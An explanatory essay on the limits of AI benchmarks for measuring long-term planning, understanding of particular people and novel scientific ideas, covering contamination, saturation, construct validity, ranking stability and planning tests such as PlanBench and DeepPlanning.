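# What benchmark performance can and cannot reveal about long-term planning, deep understanding of people and novel scientific ideas in AI systems

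## The claim about benchmarks and the three abilities it names

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores are easy to rank, and people draw broad conclusions from them. In 2020 Lukas Finnveden, who writes on AI forecasting, tried to work out what GPT-3's published results implied about when human-level AI would arrive. GPT-3 was then OpenAI's largest language model, a program that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden wrote that no score on those tests, however high, would give "much direct evidence" of the ability to "form longer term plans, deeply understand particular humans or to generate novel scientific ideas".

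Finnveden immediately qualified this judgement. He did not want to dismiss the possibility that systems would get better at these things if developers scaled them up massively, which in 2020 meant larger models with more data and computation. His best guess was that a scaled-up model that beat all the tests would still do a lot worse than people at many important tasks, though he thought some simple variation on such a model might turn out to be very capable. He also saw some value in the scores. He expected that developers could quite easily adapt a model with near-top scores to customer service, scheduling or looking up papers, because several of the tests resemble parts of that work: making sense of ambiguous text, recalling large numbers of answers, searching a document for a fact and noticing when the fact is not there.

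### What the tests asked of GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, ran GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing datasets and several tasks of their own. The model translated between English and French, German or Romanian. It also answered trivia questions from memory, answered questions about paragraphs it was given, picked the most likely ending for a story, did arithmetic and unscrambled words. In the setting that Finnveden used, the researchers put solved examples, typically 10 to 100, before each question and left the model unchanged.

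One of the datasets, Winogrande, is a collection of pronoun puzzles. In one, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school", and the model has to identify "he" as Robert. Its score is the percentage of puzzles it gets right. That percentage means little without a comparison. Guessing between the two names would get about half of the puzzles right, and human test-takers scored 94.0% on the same questions, which is called the human baseline. GPT-3 scored 77.7%.

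Finnveden argues only briefly for his negative judgement, which rests mainly on the preceding survey of what the tests contain. The puzzle about Robert takes some knowledge of mornings and schools, but no planning, because the task is over once the model has named a boy. It takes no deep understanding of people, because Robert is nobody in particular, and no new idea, because whoever wrote the puzzle already knew the answer. Much the same is true of the translations, the trivia and the sums. A perfect score would not change this, since a model with 100% has only answered more questions of that kind.

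Finnveden also worried about what a high score means, even for the skill a test is supposed to measure. People look at a question and see the reasoning they would use to solve it, but a model may reach the answer through statistical regularities in how people write such questions. Finnveden thought this was common. Test makers had responded by keeping only the questions that some language model got wrong, which makes tests harder but also makes it less clear how a score relates to anything outside the test. He would have been more impressed by a single model that reached human level on nearly all of the datasets from at most 100 examples each, because so few examples leave less room for picking up accidental patterns.

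Brown and colleagues themselves expected that scaling up pure text prediction would probably run into limits, and they suggested that useful systems might have to take goal-directed actions as well as make predictions. One remedy they proposed was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others. Developers have since used it extensively, so a guess about a bigger GPT-3 does not apply unchanged to the systems of 2026.

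### Harness, saturation and contamination

The harness, which many authors call a "scaffold", is the software between a model and the questions. It gives the model its instructions and, in newer tests, tools and memory. For GPT-3 it did little more than paste the examples above the question. It matters much more for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and act on a computer as they go. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, measured this effect on a set of programming tasks called SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness alone moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by up to 15%. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Scores on plain multiple-choice tests are less sensitive to the setup. When Epoch AI varied the prompt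 and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, and with so few questions that spread could have been chance.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 on GPQA, the larger set that includes GPQA-Diamond, compared with 70% for human experts. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. John Pavlus wrote in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) that new benchmarks "get created and solved with clockwork regularity".

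In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measure the effect with a saturation index. Their formula, reproduced in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), is exp(−R²), where R is the score gap among the top five models divided by the gap's standard error. The index is 1 when there is no gap and about 0.37 when the gap equals its standard error, and the researchers call saturation high from 0.7 upwards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, reports that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation. A saturated benchmark no longer ranks the leading models. Saturation does not show whether those models have mastered the skill the benchmark is named after, and it gives no information about skills the benchmark does not test.

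Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without improving the ability being tested. GPT-3 learned largely from web text, and many benchmarks are also on the web. Brown and colleagues tried to filter out the overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every test question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored the model on the rest. In Winograd, an older set of 273 pronoun puzzles, they flagged 45% of the items and found that 132 puzzles were in the training data. The score on the unflagged puzzles was only 2.6% lower, and on most other tests the difference was negligible. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of contamination on pronoun puzzles, and it was small. Contamination does more harm to a test of discovery,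 because an answer the model could have read somewhere doesn't show that it discovered anything.

### Turning the three abilities into something testable

Finnveden left his three phrases undefined, which is fair enough in a remark made in passing. A test needs something tighter.

Long-term planning can mean choosing actions towards a goal, and revising them, when the consequences show only after weeks, months or years. For example, a couple opening a café settle on a lease, a menu and two employees in March. In November they learn from the heating bill and the empty weekday tables which of those choices was a mistake, and they have to decide what to change with the money they have left. Following the forty-page manual for the coffee machine also takes many steps in the right order, but somebody else has chosen the steps. Carrying out a given plan is easier than planning, and a task can last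 for hours without requiring anything more. A test of planning therefore has to give the system a goal without a plan, and something has to go wrong along the way.

Testing how well a model runs a real café through its first year takes a year, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. One good year also proves little, because a mediocre plan can succeed by luck. Distinguishing good planning from luck takes many cafés. A simulation can run through the year in an afternoon and repeat it as often as needed, but a programmer or another language model decides how the customers behave.

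A workable definition of understanding a particular person is knowing them well enough to predict where they differ from similar people. Suppose Anna is a 40-year-old engineer, and survey data shows that most engineers her age would accept a promotion with a third more pay. Only someone who knew Anna, such as her sister, could predict that she would turn it down because the new job means managing others and her last attempt at that made her ill. If a system predicts 80% of Anna's answers to a questionnaire, but the typical answers of engineers her age would have matched 78% of them, the system has learned very little about Anna.

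GPT-3's tests do touch on understanding people in general. One item in LAMBADA, a dataset in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, is a tense conversation between two people about an unplanned pregnancy. Supplying that word takes some idea of what anyone in that position would fear. GPT-3 got 86.4% of LAMBADA right, but the dataset contains no real people for the model to know.

A test about Anna would need correct answers about her, and most of that information is private. She can say whether a prediction is right, but an outsider usually can't, and the most useful material, such as her diaries and messages, is what she has most reason to keep private. She may also answer the same question differently two weeks later, in which case even a perfect model of her would score below 100%. The definition also covers less than Finnveden's word "deeply" suggests. A friend who understands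 Anna can explain why she refused and knows what to say to her afterwards, and a correct prediction captures only part of that.

A novel scientific idea is a question, hypothesis, method or result that nobody knew before and that survives testing. For example, a nurse notices that patients in the beds beside the lift recover more slowly than others. She suspects that the lift disturbs their sleep, and persuades the hospital to move half of them, chosen at random, to quieter beds. If the patients who moved recover faster and nobody had proposed this before, she has had a novel scientific idea, though a small one. A student who writes a faultless exam answer on sleep and healing may know far more physiology than the nurse without having had a new idea.

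Exam-style benchmarks for AI, like exams for students, test for answers that people already know, and some of their makers acknowledge this. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, each with a known and easily verified solution, so a right answer cannot be a new discovery. FrontierScience, OpenAI's science benchmark, is closer to research, with open-ended tasks and a ten-point marking scheme for each. In a task about a family of dyes called phthalocyanines, one point is for correctly describing a particular reaction that chemists use to build modified versions of them. Someone had to know that reaction to write the marking scheme. OpenAI states that the benchmark does not assess how models generate "genuinely novel hypotheses".

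It is hard to see how a benchmark could score a novel scientific idea, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Experts can give an opinion on whether the idea looks promising, or someone can test it, which may take months and a laboratory. To confirm that the idea is new, a judge also has to know the literature, including obscure papers that the judge has not read but that may be in the model's training data. Mathematics is a partial exception, since mathematicians can check a proof of a previously unresolved statement.

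### Direct and indirect evidence

The meaning of Finnveden's sentence depends largely on the word "direct". A test result is direct evidence of an ability if the task requires that ability, and indirect evidence if the task is a different one that people have reason to think correlates with it. For example, a driving examiner in the passenger seat gets direct evidence of how well someone drives. An eye test gives indirect evidence, and its strength depends on how closely eyesight is related to driving.

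Finnveden himself went on to use the GPT-3 scores as indirect evidence about longer tasks. He borrowed a framework from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra on when AI might transform society. It classes tasks by horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For GPT-3 the horizon is a single token, a word or piece of a word, which a person processes in about a quarter of a second. If it takes several days to tell whether a strategy works, the horizon is many thousands of times as long. The framework assumes that a network needs about as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to match people on long-horizon tasks as on short ones, and that only the training takes longer. If so, scores on one-word problems are evidence about when machines will manage tasks that take days. Finnveden said he did not know whether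 horizon length was a coherent notion. If it is not, the framework cannot connect the scores to planning.

He was judging the tests of 2020, which were short and had known answers. Evaluators have since built other kinds, and official bodies treat the standard kind as one tool among several. In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards agency NIST acknowledged that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

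The newer studies approach the three abilities from different distances. Harder exam questions, and statistical work on how scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together, remain mostly indirect. Researchers get closer to planning with tasks that they grade by how long a skilled person needs for them, with simulated businesses, and with agents that do real work. To test knowledge of particular people, they have models predict the answers or actions of individual volunteers and compare the predictions with what those volunteers said or did. For new ideas, they have had experts rate research proposals without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them, and have then carried proposals out. They have also given models problems that nobody had solved, among them the research problems in mathematics that Epoch AI's staff discuss in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*

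## How a score can support a claim about an ability

Suppose a developer writes 200 short cases about small businesses. Each case ends with a decision for the owner and four options, and an expert picks one. A model picks the same option as the expert in 160 cases, and the developer announces that it can plan. This claim goes well beyond the 160 answers, because the developer is assuming that the model would do about as well on other cases of this kind, that it does well because it can plan, and that it would therefore plan well for a real business.

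### From the score to the world outside the test

Estimating the expected score on similar cases from the observed score is largely a matter of statistics. Even if the developer drew the cases at random from a large pool, luck in the draw leaves a margin of error. For a score of 160 out of 200, the usual 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. That interval does not account for a biased draw, or for cases that were in the model's training data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Students sit it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a score on them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

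The developer can infer planning ability from the expected score only if systems that can plan mostly pass and systems that can't mostly fail. A model that always picks the most cautious option might agree with the expert most of the time without planning. An able model might fail because it put its answers in the wrong format, and Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed demanded a specific format. The developer also has to define "planning". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) distinguishes people's loose notion of an ability from the exact definition a test maker uses, and argues that nobody can properly validate a test before settling that definition.

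A model that can plan for a café in a written test may still fail to do so in a real one. A written case supplies the facts that matter, but a real owner has to notice the heating bill among forty other letters. To know whether the ability carries over, researchers have to compare test scores with results in real businesses.

### Construct validity, and how often anyone checks it

A score's construct validity is the degree to which it is evidence about the ability in question. The concept has several parts and comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly.

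A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. The 200 cases cover planning poorly, because nothing goes wrong after the decision and the model never has to revise it. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance, so models with higher scores should go on to run businesses better. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as part of criterion validity, which also includes comparison with an external measure available now. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability or closely related ones. It has discriminant validity if its scores don't closely track those from tests of unrelated abilities. If the planning score rises and falls with a spelling score, the developer has little reason to call it a planning score.

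To see how often benchmark makers attend to any of this, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers assessed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-language request, while 40.7% used invented tasks. One invented task is meant to test theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others. The model reads made-up conversations and answers questions about what the speakers believe. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most gave readers no way to tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance.

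Of the articles, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. That count is generous because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured what users want better than earlier designs did. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. These percentages are somewhat rough, since agreement between two reviewers who read the same 46 articles was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, so it misses most of the newer tests in which models work as agents.

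A whole collection of benchmarks can have gaps in its content, just as a single test can. An academic project, *AI Agents for Human Work*, mapped the tasks in agent benchmarks to the real-world work they represent. The benchmarks concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields. According to a summary of the project, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, the benchmarks together covered 56.5% of work activities. GDPval, the broadest, asks for work products from 44 occupations and covered 47.8% on its own. When the researchers counted 41 broad skills instead of activities, the combined coverage rose to 85.4%, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on what is counted. A benchmark can also cover a kind of work while testing little of it, for example by including a shop manager's work but asking only for one memo.

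### What a pass and a fail are worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 300 have some ability, so before any test a given system has a 30% chance of having it. Systems with the ability pass the test 95% of the time, while those without it pass 60% of the time, perhaps because the test rewards cautious-sounding answers.

Of the 300 systems with the ability, 285 pass, as do 420 of the 700 without it. Only 285 of the 705 passes, about 40%, come from systems with the ability, so a pass raises the probability that a system has it only slightly, from 30% to about 40%. A fail is far more informative because just 15 of the 295 systems that fail have the ability, which lowers the probability to about 5%.

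Passing is weak evidence here because so many systems without the ability also pass. A higher pass rate among systems that have the ability would hardly help, but a test that is harder to fake would. If only 5% of the systems without the ability passed, a pass would raise the probability that a system has it to 89%. A second pass on a test of the same kind would raise the probability only from 40% to about 52%, even if the two tests were independent. If the same cautious-sounding answers work on both tests, the second pass adds almost nothing.

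The value of a fail as evidence depends on how well the tester ran the test. Suppose the harness cuts off long responses. This ruins carefully worked-out plans but leaves lucky guesses intact, so able systems now pass only 60% of the time. Then 180 of the 300 able systems pass, along with 420 of the others, so 30% of the 600 systems that pass are able. Of the 400 that fail, 120 are able, which is also 30%. Able systems make up the same share of all 1,000 systems, so neither a pass nor a fail is evidence about the ability.

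The way a model is hosted can greatly lower its score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI tested one open model, GLM-4.6, through 15 companies that host it. On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored around 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others. The causes included cut-off responses and settings that never reached the model. Someone who tested it through only one of the worst hosts would have badly underestimated its ability.

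The same arithmetic applies to Finnveden's remark about GPT-3's tests. A system that cannot plan at all should be about as good at pronoun puzzles as an otherwise similar one that can. If both pass equally often, a pass doesn't change the probability that a system can plan, however hard the puzzles are.

### Exams made for people

Many of the tests that developers report, including law and university entrance exams, were written for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a model's score on such a test need not mean the same thing as a person's. They compare giving these tests to models to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

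Psychologists calibrate a test on a defined group, say English-speaking adults. They try out draft questions, look at which answers go together and keep the ones that seem to reflect the same trait. In the simple model that Sühr and colleagues use, the answer to question *i* is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, λ_i is how strongly the question responds to it, α_i is a fixed offset and ε_i is noise. To compare two groups, a researcher needs members with the same level of the trait to give the same spread of answers, whichever group they belong to. This is called measurement invariance. Nobody can assume it for models, because the psychologists estimated the numbers in the formula from people.

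A model can get a fairly ordinary score on a personality test even if its answers don't depend on the questions. These tests mix statements such as "I am talkative" with reversed ones such as "I am quiet". A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets a 4 for the first and, once the scorer has flipped it, a 2 for the second, which average to 3. In one human sample, the averages for the different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like a fairly ordinary person. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports a similar problem with human tests of sexism, racism and morality, whose scores were a poor guide to how models behaved in practical tasks.

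The objection is weaker for skills. A program works or fails regardless of who wrote it, and in that narrow sense a model's score on a programming exam means the same as a person's. The problem is that people also infer other abilities from the score. A teenager who wins mathematics competitions can almost certainly follow a recipe and remember what she agreed to yesterday. Examiners never check for these abilities because they go together in people, but they may not go together in a model.

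Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, applies this to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. People may well need deep insight to solve them, but he argues that it is an open question whether models do, especially as the test checks only the final answer. He also points out that models did about equally well on the harder and the easier questions in GPQA, while human experts' advantage over non-experts was twice as large on the harder ones. That suggests the models found their answers in a different way from the experts. Newer models have long overtaken the ones in Fodor's examples, but higher scores do not show how a model gets its answers.

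A practical reply is that nobody needs a theory of the ability as long as the score predicts something useful. An insurer can try five models on last year's claims, pick the best and check over the following month that it still sorts claims correctly. The insurer doesn't need to know whether the model understands insurance. Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher, takes a similar view of his whole field in *Benchmarking Culture*, where he writes that it "has no foundation beyond evaluation" and means this as a description rather than a complaint. The reply works best for something like weather forecasting, one of the cases in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), because a forecaster can check the prediction the next day.

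This approach works much less well for the three abilities Finnveden named. To show that a score predicts good long-term planning, we need records of long-term plans and their outcomes. To show that it predicts understanding of Anna, the engineer who turned down a promotion, we need to know a lot about her. Such information is scarce, and without it the prediction rests on a theory about why people or models that do well on the short test should also do well at the real task. Scores also become less predictive when people train for the test. Fodor mentions that coaching raises people's scores on the part of an IQ test they have practised, but makes the test worse at predicting their performance on other tasks. Developers can train a model for a test far more thoroughly than any tutor can coach a person.

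### Networks of related measures

If direct checks are scarce, the theory needs another source. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) proposes borrowing it from psychology. A nomological network describes how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. On their account, an ability is defined only by its place in such a network.

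Freiesleben works through the example of reasoning. Researchers first write down the map, which they can take from an established theory of human abilities. It lists the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a number sequence or drawing a logical conclusion. It also includes how reasoning should relate to other abilities, correlating with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Next they build a benchmark for each task. Two separately built benchmarks for continuing sequences should rank models similarly, and neither should contain items from the models' training data. They then combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, compute it for many models and check whether its correlations with scores for working memory and emotional intelligence match the map.

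Scores may not fit the map of how abilities relate. Some studies suggest, for example, that models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The reasoning benchmark may be bad, or the map may be wrong for language models, and we cannot tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark makers have so little practice at validation, but he accepts that a map drawn for people may need changing.

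Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the ability exist inside the test-taker and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for language models. Researchers who study the models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but few for anything as broad as reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account concerns whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score, not what exists inside the model. Freiesleben objects that it gives little help with saying what reasoning is, though he thinks it could become a useful supplement once researchers have settled that.

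Borsboom objects to networks because correlations, however strong, are not enough to show that a test measures an ability. Freiesleben replies that a real cause would at least produce the expected correlations, so they are still worth checking. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) raises a more practical problem. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and the "abilities" that statisticians extract from benchmark scores often reflect model size. Agreement between two tests is therefore easy to find and is weak evidence that they measure the same ability. Showing that planning is a separate ability requires a planning test whose scores do not simply follow model size.

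A network needs some measurements that are close to the ability itself, which is a further problem for Finnveden's three abilities. Even if ten short quizzes about business decisions agreed perfectly with one another, their agreement would not show whether any of them has much to do with running a business for a year.

### Why rankings can hold when scores do not

Machine-learning researchers did without most of this validation for decades, and their field advanced anyway. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt tries to explain why in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In his view, they are scientifically useful mainly for ranking models, because absolute scores rarely carry over even between similar datasets.

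The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs have to label. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it in 2019. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. We would expect this if the new photographs were harder for every model by a similar amount. Hardt describes a more extreme case, in which researchers filled a dataset called ImageNot with noisy material from the web, made it as different from ImageNet as they could, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

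Hardt does not expect the same stability from language models. Their developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed text, so a worse model may score higher because it was trained more for a particular test. When testers combine many tasks into one benchmark, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. And as models become more capable than the people who grade them, testers use other models as judges, which tend to favour their own answers. According to Quanta Magazine, Hardt thinks benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed.

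One repair corrects for unequal practice by training every model on the same practice material before each test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Without the extra training, the average was 0.51, meaning that two benchmarks put about three-quarters of model pairs in the same order. With it, the average rose to 0.74, or about 87% of pairs. However, the models were small, and the method needs a benchmark with at least 1,000 practice examples, which no one has for discoveries. Most users also want to know how well a model works when deployed, and for that purpose Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models without the extra training.

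Newer systems can rank differently even on tests of the same kind. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, built one of its benchmarks by extending GDPval with new tasks. It then compared scores on the public GDPval tasks with scores on the new ones.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
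| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All five scores fell, as on ImageNet, but this time the ranking changed, and Fable 5 moved from last place to first. The other four models were within 1.5 points of each other on the public set, so some change in their order was likely anyway. That doesn't explain Fable 5's rise, because it had been almost six points behind the next model. The others may have been trained more on material like the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may differ from the originals in some way that suits Fable 5. Mercor also has a commercial reason to show that public benchmarks are unreliable.

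Even a stable ranking would not answer Finnveden's question. It could identify the best planner among ten models even if none of them could keep the café in business. Koyejo compares a ranking to a compass, which is enough for a developer who wants to know whether the latest version is an improvement. Someone deciding whether a system is fit to deploy needs a certificate, a score whose absolute level means something outside the test. Koyejo writes that we mostly do not yet know how to build one for open-ended systems.

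## Fixed questions with known answers

The pronoun puzzles that GPT-3 attempted in 2020 follow the most common benchmark design. Someone writes questions, decides the right answers in advance, and counts how often a model gives them. Evaluators have since used this design for all three of Finnveden's abilities. They test planning with puzzles and travel itineraries, understanding of people with very short stories, and science with exam questions that most graduates would fail.

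### Puzzles with blocks

In competitions for conventional planning software, programs search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned problems of this kind into questions for language models. Its best-known part is a set of 600 puzzles about stacking blocks. Under the rules in the prompt, a single hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

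In one puzzle, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 put the yellow and red blocks on the table, then put the orange block on the red one. This took six actions, but four would have been enough because the red block could have stayed where it was. The plan still counted as correct because the marking program checks only that the rules permit every action and that the plan reaches the goal.

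GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the puzzles, and InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, solved 6.8%. By September 2024, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8%.

PlanBench also includes disguised versions of the puzzles. In one, misleading words replace the normal names, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and unstacking it becomes "feast". In another, the names are random strings. The rules stay the same, and planning software solves both versions just as it solves the originals. Language models do far worse on the disguised versions. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that no ordinary model reached 5% on the version with misleading words. When they gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the strange words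 back into blocks and hands, it still scored only 10%.

The critics concluded that ordinary language models do not plan but retrieve something roughly like the solutions they have seen, which works as long as the puzzle looks familiar. They were more impressed by o1-preview, though its score also fell from 97.8% to 52.8% when the puzzles used misleading words and to 37.3% when they used random strings. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger puzzles that had normal names and needed at least 20 actions. When the researchers made 100 of the small puzzles impossible, o1-preview identified 27 as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54.

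### Changing the surface and keeping the structure

The disguised puzzles are an example of the altered-question method, in which a tester changes the surface of a question, such as the names in it, keeps the structure, and compares the scores. New benchmarks alone cannot show whether models did well on old ones because they had seen the questions. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and found that a model had reached at least 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025. Scores often drop when a new benchmark appears, but this may be because the new questions are harder. Renaming the blocks avoids this ambiguity because the underlying problem stays just as hard.

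Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 block puzzles and replaced none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the names with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 27 puzzles with the normal names and 16 with all the names replaced. It never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed or rule-breaking actions with the meaningless names. The size of the effect is uncertain with only 40 puzzles, though every comparison uses the same 40.

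A drop like this shows that the model relied partly on the familiar names, though it still solved 16 puzzles without them. Strange names also make a problem harder to keep track of. A cook would make more mistakes with a recipe that replaced "chop" with "xq7" and "simmer" with "pl2", but those mistakes wouldn't show that she couldn't cook.

The results of newer models are the strongest evidence against the critics. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 new problems of eight kinds, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and pushing boxes through a maze. Some of the stacking problems have hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The researchers have since added models from 2026. The table gives the number of problems each system solved, first with normal names and then with random strings in their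 place.

| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning software) | 234 | 234 |

The critics' claim that language models cannot solve such problems without familiar words is out of date. It fits GPT-4.1, which solved none after the names were changed. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer after the change and almost matched a competition-winning planner that does not depend on names. The planner still uses far less computing power, since it runs on a single processor core and often finishes in seconds.

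A small drop in score could mean that the model recognised the problem behind the random strings. Gemini's reasoning is partly visible, and Corrêa and colleagues saw that it often did this. It recognised the box-pushing maze, for instance, from the grid and the way objects moved. It consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of problem and never recognised the other four. Recalling known puzzles explains little of the result, however, because Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition explained the good scores, Gemini should have lost much more on the kinds it did not recognise.

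Researchers can also go beyond renaming and restate a problem in a different form. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind recast block-stacking as a formally equivalent puzzle about rewriting a graph, a set of points joined by links, with no mention of towers or gravity. They tested their own company's Gemini 3 Pro on both versions. With blocks, it found plans for puzzles with more than 100 target blocks. In the graph version, it began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently after 150. It still solved very large graph puzzles, so it had not merely memorised facts about blocks.

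The same work shows why even these large puzzles demand less planning than their length suggests. If each tower contains at most one target block, and the target that will form the base of the new tower already stands on the table, a formula gives the smallest possible number of actions:

C = Σ 2·d(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of target blocks, and d(b) is the number of blocks on top of target *b*. Moving each block out of the way takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. Each target after the first also takes two, one to pick it up and one to stack it. Three targets with four, two and no blocks on top of them therefore take 8 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 16 actions.

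A solver who knows the routine can clear each target and build the new tower without comparing any alternatives. Doing this over hundreds of steps without a mistake is an achievement for a language model, but much of the achievement is in execution. Bohnet and colleagues made the routine less suitable by putting two target blocks in each tower. Gemini's success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of puzzles it solved in the fewest actions fell from 21% to 10%. (The 21% is hard to reconcile with their statement that Gemini's successful plans for the simpler puzzles were always optimal.) Language models also did especially well on the parts of the eight-part test where the same few actions repeat. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems of one repetitive kind, but only 16 of the 45 about coordinating rovers, while an older planner solved 34 of the rover problems.

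### Constraints that bind the whole plan

In everyday planning, decisions constrain one another. An expensive hotel leaves less money for dinner, and a late train can make a museum visit impossible. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such conflicts, with 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. The model must first search a database for the relevant facts. For a travel task, the database holds about 7,700 records on trains, hotels, restaurants and sights.

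One sample itinerary takes three people from Hefei to Nanjing for two days. It starts with a train at 06:19, includes a birthday dinner, and accounts for every taxi ride between sights. On the second morning the group reaches a museum at 08:37 and waits until it opens at nine. The trip costs 2,923 yuan. If the model had scheduled the museum visit before nine, or booked one hotel room instead of the two that three people need, the plan would have failed even if the rest of it was good.

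A program checks the itinerary against 21 points of common sense, such as whether the times overlap and whether the costs add up, and against everything the traveller asked for. GPT-5.2, the best model in the original test, averaged 85.8% across these two parts but got everything right in only 35.0% of the travel tasks. Its average across travel and shopping was 44.6%. On Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, which Alibaba updated in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 58.9% overall and 61.5% on travel. Newer models may well score higher.

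The update also corrected some errors in the shopping answer key and revised several tasks. As a result, GPT-5.2's shopping score rose from 54.2% to 61.4% without any change to the model.

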